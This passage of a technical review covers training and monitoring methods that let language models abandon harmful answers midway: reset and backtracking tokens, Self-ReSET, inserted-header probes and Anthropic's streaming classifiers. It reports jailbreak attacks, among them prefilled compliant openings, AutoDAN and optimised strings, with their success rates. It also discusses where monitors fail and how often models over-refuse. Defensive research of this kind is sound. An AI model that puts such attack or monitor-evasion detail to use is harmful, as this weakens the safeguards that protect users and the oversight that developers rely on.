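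$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(R\,y^+ \mid x\,h)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big].$$

The first term rewards the model for resetting after a harmful opening and then answering safely. The second rewards it for answering safely from the start.

The probability of *h* itself is missing from this loss, for a reason that the chain rule makes clear:

$$\log p_\theta(h\,R\,y^+ \mid x) = \log p_\theta(h \mid x) + \log p_\theta(R\,y^+ \mid x\,h).$$

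Training on the whole sequence would raise both terms on the right, and raising the first would teach the model to begin harmful answers. The researchers left out the first term, so the model learned only what to do after a harmful opening.

Preference tuning follows, with two kinds of pair. To teach the model when to reset, the researchers preferred a harmful opening followed by a reset and a safe answer over the full unsafe answer. To teach it when not to, they preferred an uninterrupted safe answer over a safe opening followed by a reset and an unsafe answer. The method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

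$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the better answer, *y<sub>l</sub>* the worse one, *p*<sub>ref</sub> the model before this stage, *σ* the logistic function and *β* a constant. Both answers in a pair share the same opening, so its probability cancels, and the training acts only on what the model does next.

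In the pairs meant to discourage resets, the worse answer contains both a needless reset and harmful content, so a model can learn to avoid the harmful content and still reset needlessly. Zhang and colleagues mention that they could have added pairs penalising a reset from one safe answer to another, but left these out for simplicity.

### What the reset token gained and cost

The researchers trained base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B and compared them with models trained on the same data without resets. With resets, the share of unsafe answers to 1,033 harmful prompts fell from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama and from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma, although Gemma's rate rose from 5% to 8% on one of the four prompt sets. Llama Guard 2 also graded the answers, so the models may partly have learned to satisfy that classifier.

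Those figures are for models that always chose the most probable token. When the researchers drew tokens at random, as chatbots usually do, the ordinary Llama model gave unsafe answers 14.4% of the time and the resetting model 2.8%. With ten attempts per prompt, an attacker got at least one unsafe answer for 66% of prompts from the ordinary model and 16% from the resetting model.

Nearly all of the benefit came from preference tuning. After fine-tuning alone, Llama reset on 0.2% of the harmful prompts and Gemma on 2.4%, and safety improved only slightly. After preference tuning, Llama reset on 49.9% and Gemma on 60.6%.

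Each reset wastes the tokens generated before it. On the harmful prompts, users of the Llama model waited about one extra second on average for the first token they would keep, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. On ordinary prompts the model seldom reset, so both effects were small.

The resets also helped against attacks that the training had not covered. The results for Llama were as follows.

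| Attack | Success without resets | Success with resets | Answers with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied compliant opening | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| Long role-play prompt (AutoDAN) | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Optimised string of characters | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| String optimised to prevent resets as well | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |

The last attack is hard because the attacker has to find a string that makes the harmful answer likely while keeping the probability of a reset token below about 0.7% at every position.

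The role-play result shows a different weakness, which is that the model can take back its first attempt and then write another harmful answer. Since 84.5% of answers contained a reset and 37.0% were unsafe, at least 21.5% were both. This probably happened because the misleading prompt was still there after the reset. Zhang and colleagues point out that a company could avoid the problem by returning a fixed refusal whenever the model resets.

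### A bias that works like a change-of-mind bound

The researchers could make resets rarer without retraining. Before choosing each token, a model gives every candidate a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Adding a negative number *b* to the reset token's score makes it less likely. If the model always writes the highest-scoring token, it resets only when

$$\ell_R - \max_{v \neq R} \ell_v > -b,$$

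where *ℓ* is the score. With no bias, the reset token only has to be ahead of every alternative. With a bias of −5 it has to be *e*⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the best alternative.

This works like the change-of-mind bound in Resulaj and colleagues' model. Raising either one reduces reversals, which saves effort but leaves more errors uncorrected. A bias of −5 removed most of the delay with little loss of safety. At −20, the Llama model gave about twice as many unsafe answers as with no bias.

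That loss is surprisingly small, because a bias of −20 requires the reset token to be almost 500 million times as probable as the next most probable token. Even doubled, 1.5% is only 3%, which is below the ordinary model's 5.2%. Either the model gave many of its resets a probability close to 1, or the training had also made its first attempts safer.

The parallel has limits. In the human model, the bound applies to a running total, and the chance to reverse ends after a fraction of a second. The language model computes the reset score afresh from the whole text at every token, so it can reset at any point in the response. If the software draws tokens at random, a 1% chance of a reset at each token gives an 87% chance of at least one in 200 tokens. A bias of −5 cuts that to about 1.4%.

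Developers can apply the same kind of control to refusals. *Beyond Safe Data*, a 2026 paper on safety in early training, describes related work in which models write refusal tokens whose probability a developer can adjust.

### Does the model reconsider, or has it learned a routine?

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a user asks for a manifesto urging union workers to violence. The ordinary model writes it, while the resetting model writes "Sure," followed by the reset token, then asks the user to explain what they want in a non-violent way.

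The model had written only a word and a comma before it reset, and neither was harmful. It might have reset because the word showed that it was about to comply with a request it already represented as dangerous. Or it might have learned to answer alarming requests with a throwaway phrase, then a reset, then something safe. This learned pattern would still make the model safer, but it would not be a change of mind, because the model would never have been on course to help.

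The frequency of resets suggests that resetting is a routine for the model. The ordinary Llama model gave unsafe answers to about one prompt in twenty, while the model trained to reset did so on half of the prompts. Most of those resets probably did not prevent a harmful answer. In two of the paper's other examples, the model declines to help with fake news, resets, and declines again. In a third, it writes a threatening message to an actor and never resets.

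However, whether the models reset depends partly on the request, since they almost never reset on ordinary tasks. It also depends on how the answer opens. After fine-tuning alone, Llama reset on 0.2% of prompts when it wrote its own opening and on 66.7% when an attacker supplied a compliant one. After preference tuning, those figures rose to 49.9% and 98.9%. Preference tuning seems to have added many resets that depend on the request to a smaller number that depend on how the answer has begun.

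A better test would keep the harmful request the same and change only the opening of the response. Researchers could supply three openings of equal length: one that starts to comply, one that drifts to a harmless subject and one that refuses. A model that reconsiders based on evidence should reset far more often after the first opening, while a model following a routine would reset about equally often after all three.

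Researchers could also vary the timing, using answers that turn harmful after 20, 60 or 150 tokens. If evidence causes the resets, they should come shortly after the answer turns harmful, however early or late that happens. Resulaj and colleagues used similar reasoning when they checked whether reversals followed the dots' last movements. The openings should come from the model's own earlier samples, since models can sometimes tell when someone else has inserted text.

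*SafeRI* (2026), a method for models that process images as well as text, would make such a test easier because it separates detecting harm from responding to it. One component scores the model's internal state for risk as the model writes each token. A high score switches on a small add-on trained to write a short transition, such as "I should stop here", and then a safe continuation. Researchers can check whether the score tracks the harm, without inferring from the model's wording whether the harm was detected.

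### Going back part of the way

Restarting makes sense when the request itself is harmful, but if a model has written pages of correct code and then one offensive comment, restarting needlessly discards the code. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to return to a chosen point in the response.

A model using this method writes a backtrack token, repeats the harmful passage word for word, writes a replace token, and then writes a safe substitute. The software uses the repeated passage to identify what to remove. As with the reset token, the loss covers the correction but not the original harmful passage. With separate tokens for different kinds of harm, a developer can adjust the bias for each kind separately, so a medical researcher could relax one rule and keep the others.

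The researchers tested partial backtracking on 100 answers that began helpfully and then turned toxic. They had the model continue from partway through the toxic passage. Gemma 2 9B gave a harmful continuation 52% of the time after ordinary instruction training, 45% with a resetting method and 9% with partial backtracking. The model's scores on two mathematics tests hardly changed.

The comparison with resetting is less direct than it looks because Sel and colleagues credit the resetting method to Qi and colleagues, whose training does not use a reset token. The test answers also closely resembled the partial-backtracking training data. Still, the questions in this test were not obviously harmful, so to succeed a model had to respond to the content of the answer as it developed rather than to an alarming request.

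### Rewarding useful deletions

Deleting a harmful passage by repeating it is slow. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), Sel, Keshava and colleagues replaced the repetition with a token that gives the number of tokens to delete. The software removes that many from the user's screen, and the model carries on writing. On answers that needed a correction, this saved about 73 tokens compared with the 2025 format.

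They also changed the training examples. They took good answers from the model they were about to train and inserted a harmful passage at a random but plausible place. This way they knew exactly how much to delete, and the text after the deletion was already in the model's own style.

Next came reinforcement learning, with a second language model, the critic, grading the answers.

| What the model does | Reward |
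|---|---|
| Writes a clean answer and deletes nothing | +1 |
| Leaves harmful text in place | −1 |
| Deletes harmless text | −0.5 |
| Deletes harmful text and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes harmful text and continues badly | −0.2 |

Like the bets in van den Berg and colleagues' experiment, these rewards imply a threshold. Suppose that the model's latest passage is harmful with probability *p*, that the rest of the answer is clean, and that a needed correction succeeds with probability *s*. Deleting the passage earns more on average when

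$$p\,[\,s - 0.2(1-s)\,] - 0.5(1-p) > (1-p) - p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1.5}{2.3 + 1.2s}.$$

If corrections always succeed, the model should delete anything with more than a 43% chance of being harmful. If they succeed half the time, the threshold rises to 52%, so a model that is bad at repairing its answers should require a higher probability of harm before deleting them.

The penalty for deleting harmless text fills the gap in the 2024 preference pairs. But a clean answer and a successfully corrected one earn the same reward, so only the risk of a bad correction discourages a model from writing something harmful and then deleting it.

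On a set of harmful queries from real chatbot conversations, attacks succeeded against the original models 24% to 28% of the time. Training on the inserted passages alone lowered the rate to between 14% and 17%, and reinforcement learning lowered it further, to 1% or 2%. General knowledge and mathematics scores stayed the same. With a much weaker critic, which was right 82% of the time, attacks still succeeded only 2% to 4% of the time.

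Sel and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also taught the models to avoid writing harmful text in the first place, but their ablation supports this only modestly. When they stopped one trained model from using its deletion tokens, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the original model's 24%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on deleting text. When they blocked deletions only in the middle of an answer, the rate was 7%, so many of the useful deletions came well after the opening.

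### Practising recovery inside the reasoning

A reasoning model can change course without deleting anything, because its thinking comes before its answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this by giving them flawed reasoning to continue. For some harmful requests, the model had to continue from 500 words of another model's unsafe reasoning, and for some harmless ones, from overcautious reasoning that was heading for a refusal. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model had to abandon the supplied reasoning to earn it.

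On an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this training raised the share of safe answers after supplied unsafe reasoning to 99%, compared with 79% for plain reinforcement learning. Over-refusal also fell, with helpfulness on harmless requests that sound alarming rising from 78% to 92%, presumably because the model had also practised abandoning mistaken refusals. When the researchers supplied safe reasoning during training instead, the model did worse than with no supplied reasoning, because it could earn the reward by following that reasoning without correcting anything.

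Peng and colleagues also recorded when the model first reconsidered after they inserted unsafe reasoning. About 31% of first reconsiderations came in the first quarter of the model's own thinking, 32% in the second, 25% in the third and 12% in the last. A model that simply reacted to the end of the inserted text would have reconsidered mostly at the start, so the timing rules out that explanation. However, a habit of pausing at random moments could produce a similar spread.

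### Self-ReSET, step by step

All of these methods need someone to supply or construct at least some of the mistakes, whereas *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses mistakes the model makes itself. Despite its name, the method comes from a different team than the reset token and does not use one. The model learns to change the direction of its reasoning instead. Training uses 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests and works as follows.

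1. The model writes 16 attempts at each request, with reasoning and a final answer.
2. A streaming monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, labels every token of the reasoning as safe or unsafe, judging the text up to that point.
3. If two labels in a row are unsafe, the software cuts the reasoning at its first unsafe token.
4. The software stores the request and the cut-off reasoning in a buffer of 256 entries. When the buffer is full, the oldest entry drops out.
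5. In later rounds, the model starts from stored entries first and from fresh requests only when none are left. It writes 16 continuations from each.
6. Each continuation earns 1 or 0. On a harmful request, a safe answer earns 1. On a harmless request, the answer has to be safe and also not a refusal.
7. The training makes continuations that beat their group's average more likely and the others less likely. It acts only on the new tokens, never on the stored reasoning.

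The strength of the push in the last step is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of continuation *i*. If 4 of the 16 continuations recover, each of those gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so rare recoveries count for a lot. If all 16 have the same result, there is nothing to learn from and the software drops the group. Attempts that started from the buffer never go back into it, which prevents errors from piling up on errors.

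The monitor's mistakes matter because they affect what the model practises on. In a check on 2,935 pieces of reasoning, 94.2% of those the monitor flagged were unsafe. This figure overstates the monitor's accuracy because most of the pieces were unsafe to begin with. The reported error counts imply that it missed about 35% of the unsafe pieces and flagged about 30% of the safe ones. The reward limits the damage, since a model that starts from wrongly flagged reasoning about a harmless request is still rewarded only if it helps.

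Zhang and colleagues compared the method with plain reinforcement learning and with their own reproduction of the method that uses supplied reasoning. The table gives percentages for three open reasoning models, two of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Test and model | Before training | Plain reinforcement learning | Supplied unsafe reasoning | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to disguised harmful requests, DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 48.1 | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
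| Same, DeepSeek Llama 8B | 48.8 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Same, Qwen3-8B | 56.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |
| Help with harmless requests that sound alarming, DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 91.2 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 96.4 |
| Same, DeepSeek Llama 8B | 96.4 | 91.2 | 94.4 | 98.4 |
| Same, Qwen3-8B | 98.8 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 96.4 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024), DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 51.9 | 50.2 | 52.1 | 52.9 |
| Same, DeepSeek Llama 8B | 44.4 | 46.5 | 43.5 | 47.1 |
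| Same, Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 60.0 | 62.1 | 62.3 |

Self-ReSET was the safest of these on disguised requests for every model. Over-refusal fell for two models and rose slightly for Qwen3-8B. Performance in mathematics was essentially unchanged, since the small gains on the 2024 competition did not appear consistently on the 2025 one. The method had little or no advantage on openly harmful requests, where plain reinforcement learning already did well.

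In one example of the recovery this training produces, a user asks for a puzzle in Italian whose solution is a way to fool a breathalyser. The trained model finds the request concerning, then supposes that the user might be a student curious about countermeasures. Yong and Bach found that this sort of excuse led models to comply. But this model then considers how someone could misuse the answer, and it refuses.

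Recovery was still far from reliable after a long run of unsafe reasoning. DeepSeek Qwen 7B reached a safe answer 74.8% of the time when started from 50 tokens of its own unsafe reasoning, but only 39.7% of the time when started from all of it. Qwen3-8B's rate fell much less, from 87.7% to 81.1%. On reasoning that an attacker had written to make a harmful request look mild, the two DeepSeek models recovered only 23.5% and 37% of the time, though no other method exceeded 10.5%.

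### Are a model's own mistakes better practice?

The argument for using them is about coverage. Let *π*(*h* | *x*) be the probability that a model writes the unsafe opening *h* in response to request *x*, and *f*(*h*) the probability that it then continues to a harmful answer. Its rate of harmful answers through such openings is

$$\sum_h \pi(h \mid x)\, f(h).$$

Training a model to recover from supplied openings lowers *f* for those openings, which the model may rarely write itself. Suppose that 90% of a model's own harmful answers begin with an excuse for the user and 10% with a blunt list of steps, and that it fails to recover from 80% of each kind. If it trains only on blunt lists until it fails on 10% of them, and this doesn't help it recover from excuses, its overall failure rate falls from 80% to 73%. Training on both kinds in the proportions the model writes them could lower the rate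 to 10%.

The model's slips also change as it learns, so a fixed collection goes out of date, while Self-ReSET's buffer stays current. A model's own slips are also concentrated where its judgement is weak. The reset token's early results suggest how much this can matter. After fine-tuning alone, the Llama model usually reset when it was given a compliant opening. But when it wrote its own answers, 4.8% were still unsafe, and it reset so rarely that it caught at most about one in twenty-five of the harmful ones.

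The Self-ReSET results are consistent with this argument, but they don't rule out other explanations. The "supplied" unsafe reasoning for DeepSeek Qwen 7B came from the same model before training, so the 16-point gap on disguised requests can't be due to another model's style. The gap could come from keeping the collection up to date, or from cutting the reasoning at the first sign of harm instead of after 500 words. For DeepSeek Llama 8B, where the supplied reasoning came from another model, the gap was only 1.6 points.

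Other work suggests that the source of the text may matter less than expected. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on unsafe reasoning from two models, one from the Llama family and one built on an earlier Qwen model, and the results were nearly identical. Neither source was Qwen3-4B itself, though, so the comparison did not include the model's own errors. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) compared a model's own openings with those from another model family on hard mathematics problems and found them equally useful. But those openings came from successful solutions, and learning to continue them may differ from learning to abandon a harmful answer.

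The evidence so far favours practising on fresh errors that are cut off early, but it doesn't show how much it matters which model made them. Researchers could settle this by running Self-ReSET twice, once with the buffer filled with the model's own errors and once with another model's, while keeping the requests, monitor, cutting rule and rate of replacement the same.

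## Asking a model again in the middle of its answer

Resetting, deleting and recovering all rely on the model to start the correction. Software can instead interrupt the answer and put the model back at the point where it usually decides whether to refuse. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tried this on models they had not retrained. (They are a different team from those behind the reset token and Self-ReSET.)

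### How the check works

Chat software marks each turn of a conversation with special tokens. Just before the model's reply, it adds a short fixed sequence called the assistant header. In safety training, refusals nearly always come straight after this header. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that the header had become tied to the decision to refuse, so inserting it again partway through an answer might trigger a refusal.

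At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation so far and adds the header to the copy. The next step depends on the version.

- **Rethinking:** The model writes up to 20 tokens after the header. If they contain a refusal, the software returns it and ends the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original answer continues.
- **Probe:** The model writes nothing. The software reads the hidden state at one header token, often the word "assistant", and a linear probe classifies the conversation as harmful or harmless.

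Rethinking once every 100 tokens increases the text the model has to generate by up to 20%. A probe check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, while a separate guard model takes nearly 500 milliseconds to process a 10,000-token answer. But the probe needs access to hidden states, so the researchers could use only rethinking on Claude Sonnet 4, which they had to access through Anthropic's interface.

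Neither version takes back text that the user has already seen. If the checks are 100 tokens apart and the harm starts at a random point between two of them, an average of about 50 harmful tokens reach the user before the next check, even if the check never misses.

### How refusal declines with depth

Testing this required very long harmful answers, which well-trained models rarely write. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a GPT model to misbehave and collected answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They gave other models the start of one of these answers and checked whether they refused within the next 50 tokens.

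On one set of requests, supplying the first 25 tokens of the answer cut the refusal rate from nearly 100% to below 10%, even in recent models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 supplied tokens.

Models with Qi and colleagues' recovery training did better, but refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens. That training used harmful openings of at most 100 tokens, so the skill only partly carries over to longer ones. It is also easy to undo, as fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut a recovery-trained Gemma model's refusals after 100 tokens from 90% to 10%.

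Models in the Self-ReSET experiments also recovered less often from longer stretches of their own unsafe reasoning, so the decline is not just a reaction to another model's writing. The drop was small for Qwen3-8B, though.

The probe stayed near 100% in every open model tested, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. The table compares the defences on Gemma 2 9B. The ranges cover four sets of harmful requests and seven ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

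| Defence | Stopped after 500 harmful tokens | False alarms on ordinary benchmarks | False alarms on harmless requests that sound alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 0–1.5% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 0–2.0% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model if its answer was harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 0.1–3.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 91.0–94.9% | 0.1–13.2% | 1.3% |
| Rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 0–0.6% | 6.2% |
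| Probe at the inserted header | 99.7–100% | 0–1.8% | 0.4% |

The rows count different events. The first two count refusals, which the researchers found by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". A model would count as failing if it turned to safe advice without such a phrase or refused after 60 tokens, and as succeeding if it wrote "I cannot" and then carried on with the harmful answer. Tian and colleagues showed that the latter can happen often in a damaged model. The probe only has to raise a flag. Its lead over recovery training is large enough that it is probably real, but the exact size means little.

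The last column also makes the probe look better than it should, because the 0.4% counts only the probe's own flags. Gemma would still refuse 14% of those harmless requests without the probe.

### Where the signal can be read

To find out why the header helps, Zhang and colleagues measured hidden states in about 22,000 harmless and 11,000 harmful conversations, every 25 tokens up to 500. At each point they took one reading at the last written token and another at a header inserted right after it.

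Before the answer began, readings from harmful and harmless conversations overlapped. As the answers grew longer, readings at the inserted header separated into two groups, while readings at the last written token became more mixed. Across model families, probes at the header classified more than 99.5% of held-out readings correctly and were clearly more accurate than probes at the last written token. Inserting a plain line break worked much less well than inserting header tokens, so the interruption alone does not explain the effect.

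A likely reason is that the model uses the hidden state at an ordinary token mostly to choose the next word, which might be "the" or the name of a chemical. At the header, it uses the hidden state to choose how to begin a reply, and in training that choice depended on whether the request was harmful.

Still, the claim that the signal appears only at inserted tokens is too strong, because the evidence for the growing overlap at ordinary tokens is a two-dimensional plot of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two can hide a real difference.

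Later work did find the signal at ordinary tokens. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, studied attacks that disguise a request. In one kind, the request looked harmless in the model's internal state, but strong signs of harm returned while the model was writing its answer. The researchers measured each kind of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which biases the result towards finding a signal. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes probes that score every written token in 29 open models and are competitive with separate guard models. These probes combine several layers, and their training gives more weight to the tokens that look riskiest. Anthropic's deployed monitor also reads hidden states as the model writes its answer.

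Signs of harm seem to be scattered unevenly over ordinary tokens, and the header seems to gather them in one place, where even a simple probe can find them. The signs can also be uneven within a request. *Before the Last Token* (2026) found that a probe on a prompt's final token missed disguised requests that the same probe could detect at earlier tokens.

### A push to refuse that appears at the boundary

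Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the inserted-header experiment. The closest independent support comes from Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, who measured signs of harm and the push to refuse separately. For a hidden state *h*, they defined the push to refuse as

$$\text{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)},$$

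where *R* is a set of refusal words, *C* a set of compliant words, and *z* the score each word would get if the model had to choose its next word from that state. They then calculated how much each part of the network added to this quantity, and how much more it added for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

In six Qwen reasoning models, a probe could detect harm throughout the reasoning, though less well in the middle. But the MLP layers, which process each token position separately, pushed only weakly toward refusal at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning. Their contribution then jumped to a median of 16.8 at the point where the answer starts, compared with 13.9 at the same point with reasoning turned off.

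This fits the idea that safety training attaches refusal to a particular place in the conversation. Weng and colleagues compared 18 safety-trained models with their base models and found that the safety-trained models were no better at representing harm, but all 18 had a stronger push to refuse. But they did not insert a new answer boundary partway through a harmful answer, so they tested the proposed mechanism but not the defence.

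### Evidence that waits for a decision

In Resulaj and colleagues' experiment, late evidence affected the decision without any intervention. In a language model, evidence of harm can remain in the hidden states for thousands of tokens without changing the answer, even though inserting a header and running one extra step is enough to read it.

A closer parallel is Carlos Brody's suggestion that a rat's brain must become receptive to input again before the rat can reverse a decision it has committed to. Inserting the header does something like this to a model, and in the bomb puzzle the end of a sentence may have had the same effect without any intervention.

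Asking a model to decide again does not guarantee a better decision. The researchers also used disguised requests to make five models write harmful answers themselves, and checked every 25 tokens. The table gives the average success rate of four kinds of attack on 50 requests.

| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
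| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

The probe worked about equally well on Llama 2 and Ministral, so signs of harm were readable in both. When asked again in the middle of an answer, Llama 2 nearly always refused, while Ministral usually did not. *HARC* tries to close this gap between registering harm and refusing by training models so that their internal signs of the two rise together, both in the request and in the answer. Successful attacks became four to five times rarer, although the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which may explain part of the drop.

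### What a model will do and whether its text is harmful

Researchers can predict a refusal before the answer begins, even if harmful and harmless conversations overlap at that point. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a linear readout at the last token of the prompt predicted whether seven models would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996. The first-token probe in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* was tested on harder requests and scored lower, but it also did well.

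These probes predict what the model will do, whereas the inserted-header probe tests whether the text is harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for answers in progress, gives an example that shows the difference. A user asks a harmless question about the toxicity of pesticides, and several paragraphs into the answer the model starts to explain how to make one. A probe at the start could correctly predict that the model will answer, but it could not detect harmful text because none exists yet.

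Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. They asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "No" and "Certainly" as the possible replies. Shifting the hidden states in a direction associated with harm changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting them in the direction associated with refusal generally left the answer at "No", although the same shift makes models refuse ordinary requests.

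Another finding from the same team seems to conflict with the header results. Their summary for the forum LessWrong, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, reports that hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction reflected whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the end of the template tokens that follow grouped by whether the model would refuse. A probe at the header might therefore detect only that the model would refuse if it started again.

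Two results suggest that the probe detects more than refusal. DeepSeek's model often failed to refuse when given a second chance, yet the probe still flagged nearly all the harmful text. Gemma refused 14% of the harmless requests that sound alarming, but the probe flagged only 0.4% of them, so it must have left almost all of the refused requests unflagged. The header state probably contains information about both refusal and harm, with refusal more prominent until a probe is trained to detect harm.

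Researchers can also predict at the start whether the finished answer will be harmful, but less reliably. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tried this with the hidden state just after the first written token. On one set of answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the prediction was right 79% of the time, compared with about 60% for calling every answer harmless. The scores for Qwen3-8B look better, but they imply that only about one answer in 94 on the same set was harmful, so they rest on very few harmful answers.

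### Did the probe learn to recognise harm?

The harmful conversations used to train the probe came from the misaligned GPT model, and the harmless ones from two other datasets. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the GPT model's style. Style would also be easier to recognise in longer text, so detecting it could produce the same growth with depth as detecting harm. The long supplied openings in the main test also came from a misaligned GPT model.

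The disguised-request tests are the best evidence against this explanation, because the models wrote the harmful text themselves and the probe still caught most of it. But after Gemma had 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the probe flagged more than 99% of supplied harmful openings of 100 tokens, while 44% of attacks using one kind of disguised request got past it. Some of those answers may have been harmless, since the researchers counted an attack as successful whenever no check raised a flag. Even so, we would expect a large gap between supplied text and the model's own text if the probe relied partly on style. On Llama 2, after equal fine-tuning, the same attack got past the probe only 4% of the time.

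*Latent Safety Probes* (2026) found that in one test, a classifier using only response length beat a hidden-state probe in three of four model families. Length is a less serious worry in Zhang and colleagues' study because they compared harmful and harmless answers at the same depths, which largely prevents length from distinguishing the two.

The probe could also be detecting a harmful request rather than a harmful answer, since the header comes after both. *HaloGuard 2.0* warns that in typical datasets nearly every harmful answer is harmful from its first token, so a classifier can score well without using the answer. It therefore tests with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports no such test.

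Evidence from text alone also suggests that harm gets easier to detect as an answer unfolds. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) trained five text classifiers and showed them increasing shares of each answer. Their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.53 to 0.54 with the prompt alone and 0.65 to 0.70 with the full answer. On another measure of accuracy, they reached 85% to 95% of their final performance with the first 30% of the answer. These classifiers read only the text, so the hidden-state signal may grow partly because there is more harmful text to read.

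### Harm that nobody asked for

The main tests used requests that were harmful from the start, whether openly or in disguise. An answer that drifts into harm from an innocent question is a harder case, because the request contains no sign of it.

Researchers have begun to build tests for this. SingProbe includes a benchmark that tests whether a monitor raises no alarm during a safe opening and flags unsafe text soon after it begins. *AERIC* (2026) describes a hidden-state monitor for conversations in which harm comes from context rather than openly harmful wording. Neither used the inserted header.

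The clearest figures on how often unrequested harm occurs come from video. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) reports harmful footage in 23.8% of 130 streams generated from plainly harmless requests. The rate in a control group was 2.7%, which the researchers treat as their detector's false-alarm rate. The requests behind the 23.8% figure came from subject areas where harm could plausibly appear, so it does not describe ordinary use. It also may not apply to text.

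The same work points to a possible weakness in monitors that read internal states. When a video changed from safe to unsafe, the generator's stored state still contained the harmless opening, and the picture became harmful before the state reflected it. An inserted header also draws on everything already in the conversation. If several harmless paragraphs dilute the signal in the same way, the probe would react late to the answers that checking the request cannot catch.

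## Anthropic's classifier that watches the answer as it is written

A monitor that checks an answer every 100 tokens can miss dozens of harmful tokens between checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a streaming monitor that scores every token and uses little enough compute to run on all of a model's traffic. This monitor can stop an answer that the model itself would have finished.

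The classifier is called "constitutional" because Anthropic generates its training conversations from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. These rules cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system's predecessor, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38% and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

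### Judging the answer together with the request

The predecessor used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Attackers got past them by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces or by having the model answer in disguised language. In both cases, the request and the answer can each look harmless when read alone. The pieces form a recognisable question only when the answer starts to put them together, and a reader can tell that a code word in the answer is dangerous only after seeing the request that defined it.

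Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which assesses the request, then reassesses the whole exchange as the answer is written. It needed no special training, because their existing request classifier worked well when they also ran it on the answer.

Anthropic tested both designs by paying people to attack them. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. Attackers found 13 of these vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier.

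The rate fell by about half, but a count of two is small. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about a quarter of the time. The reasoning about split meanings supports the exchange classifier better than the count does. The new design also needed 50% more computing power, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

### A score at every token

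A probe avoids most of that expense by reusing what the guarded model has already computed. At token *t*, the system joins the hidden states from all of the model's layers into one long vector, *ψ<sub>t</sub>*. The probe then computes

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b,$$

where *W* and *b* are learned. The score *z<sub>t</sub>* is the log-odds that the exchange is harmful, so zero means an even chance. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would take about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

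Scores for single tokens are erratic, and one stray high score could stop a harmless answer. In training, the researchers therefore averaged the last 16 scores:

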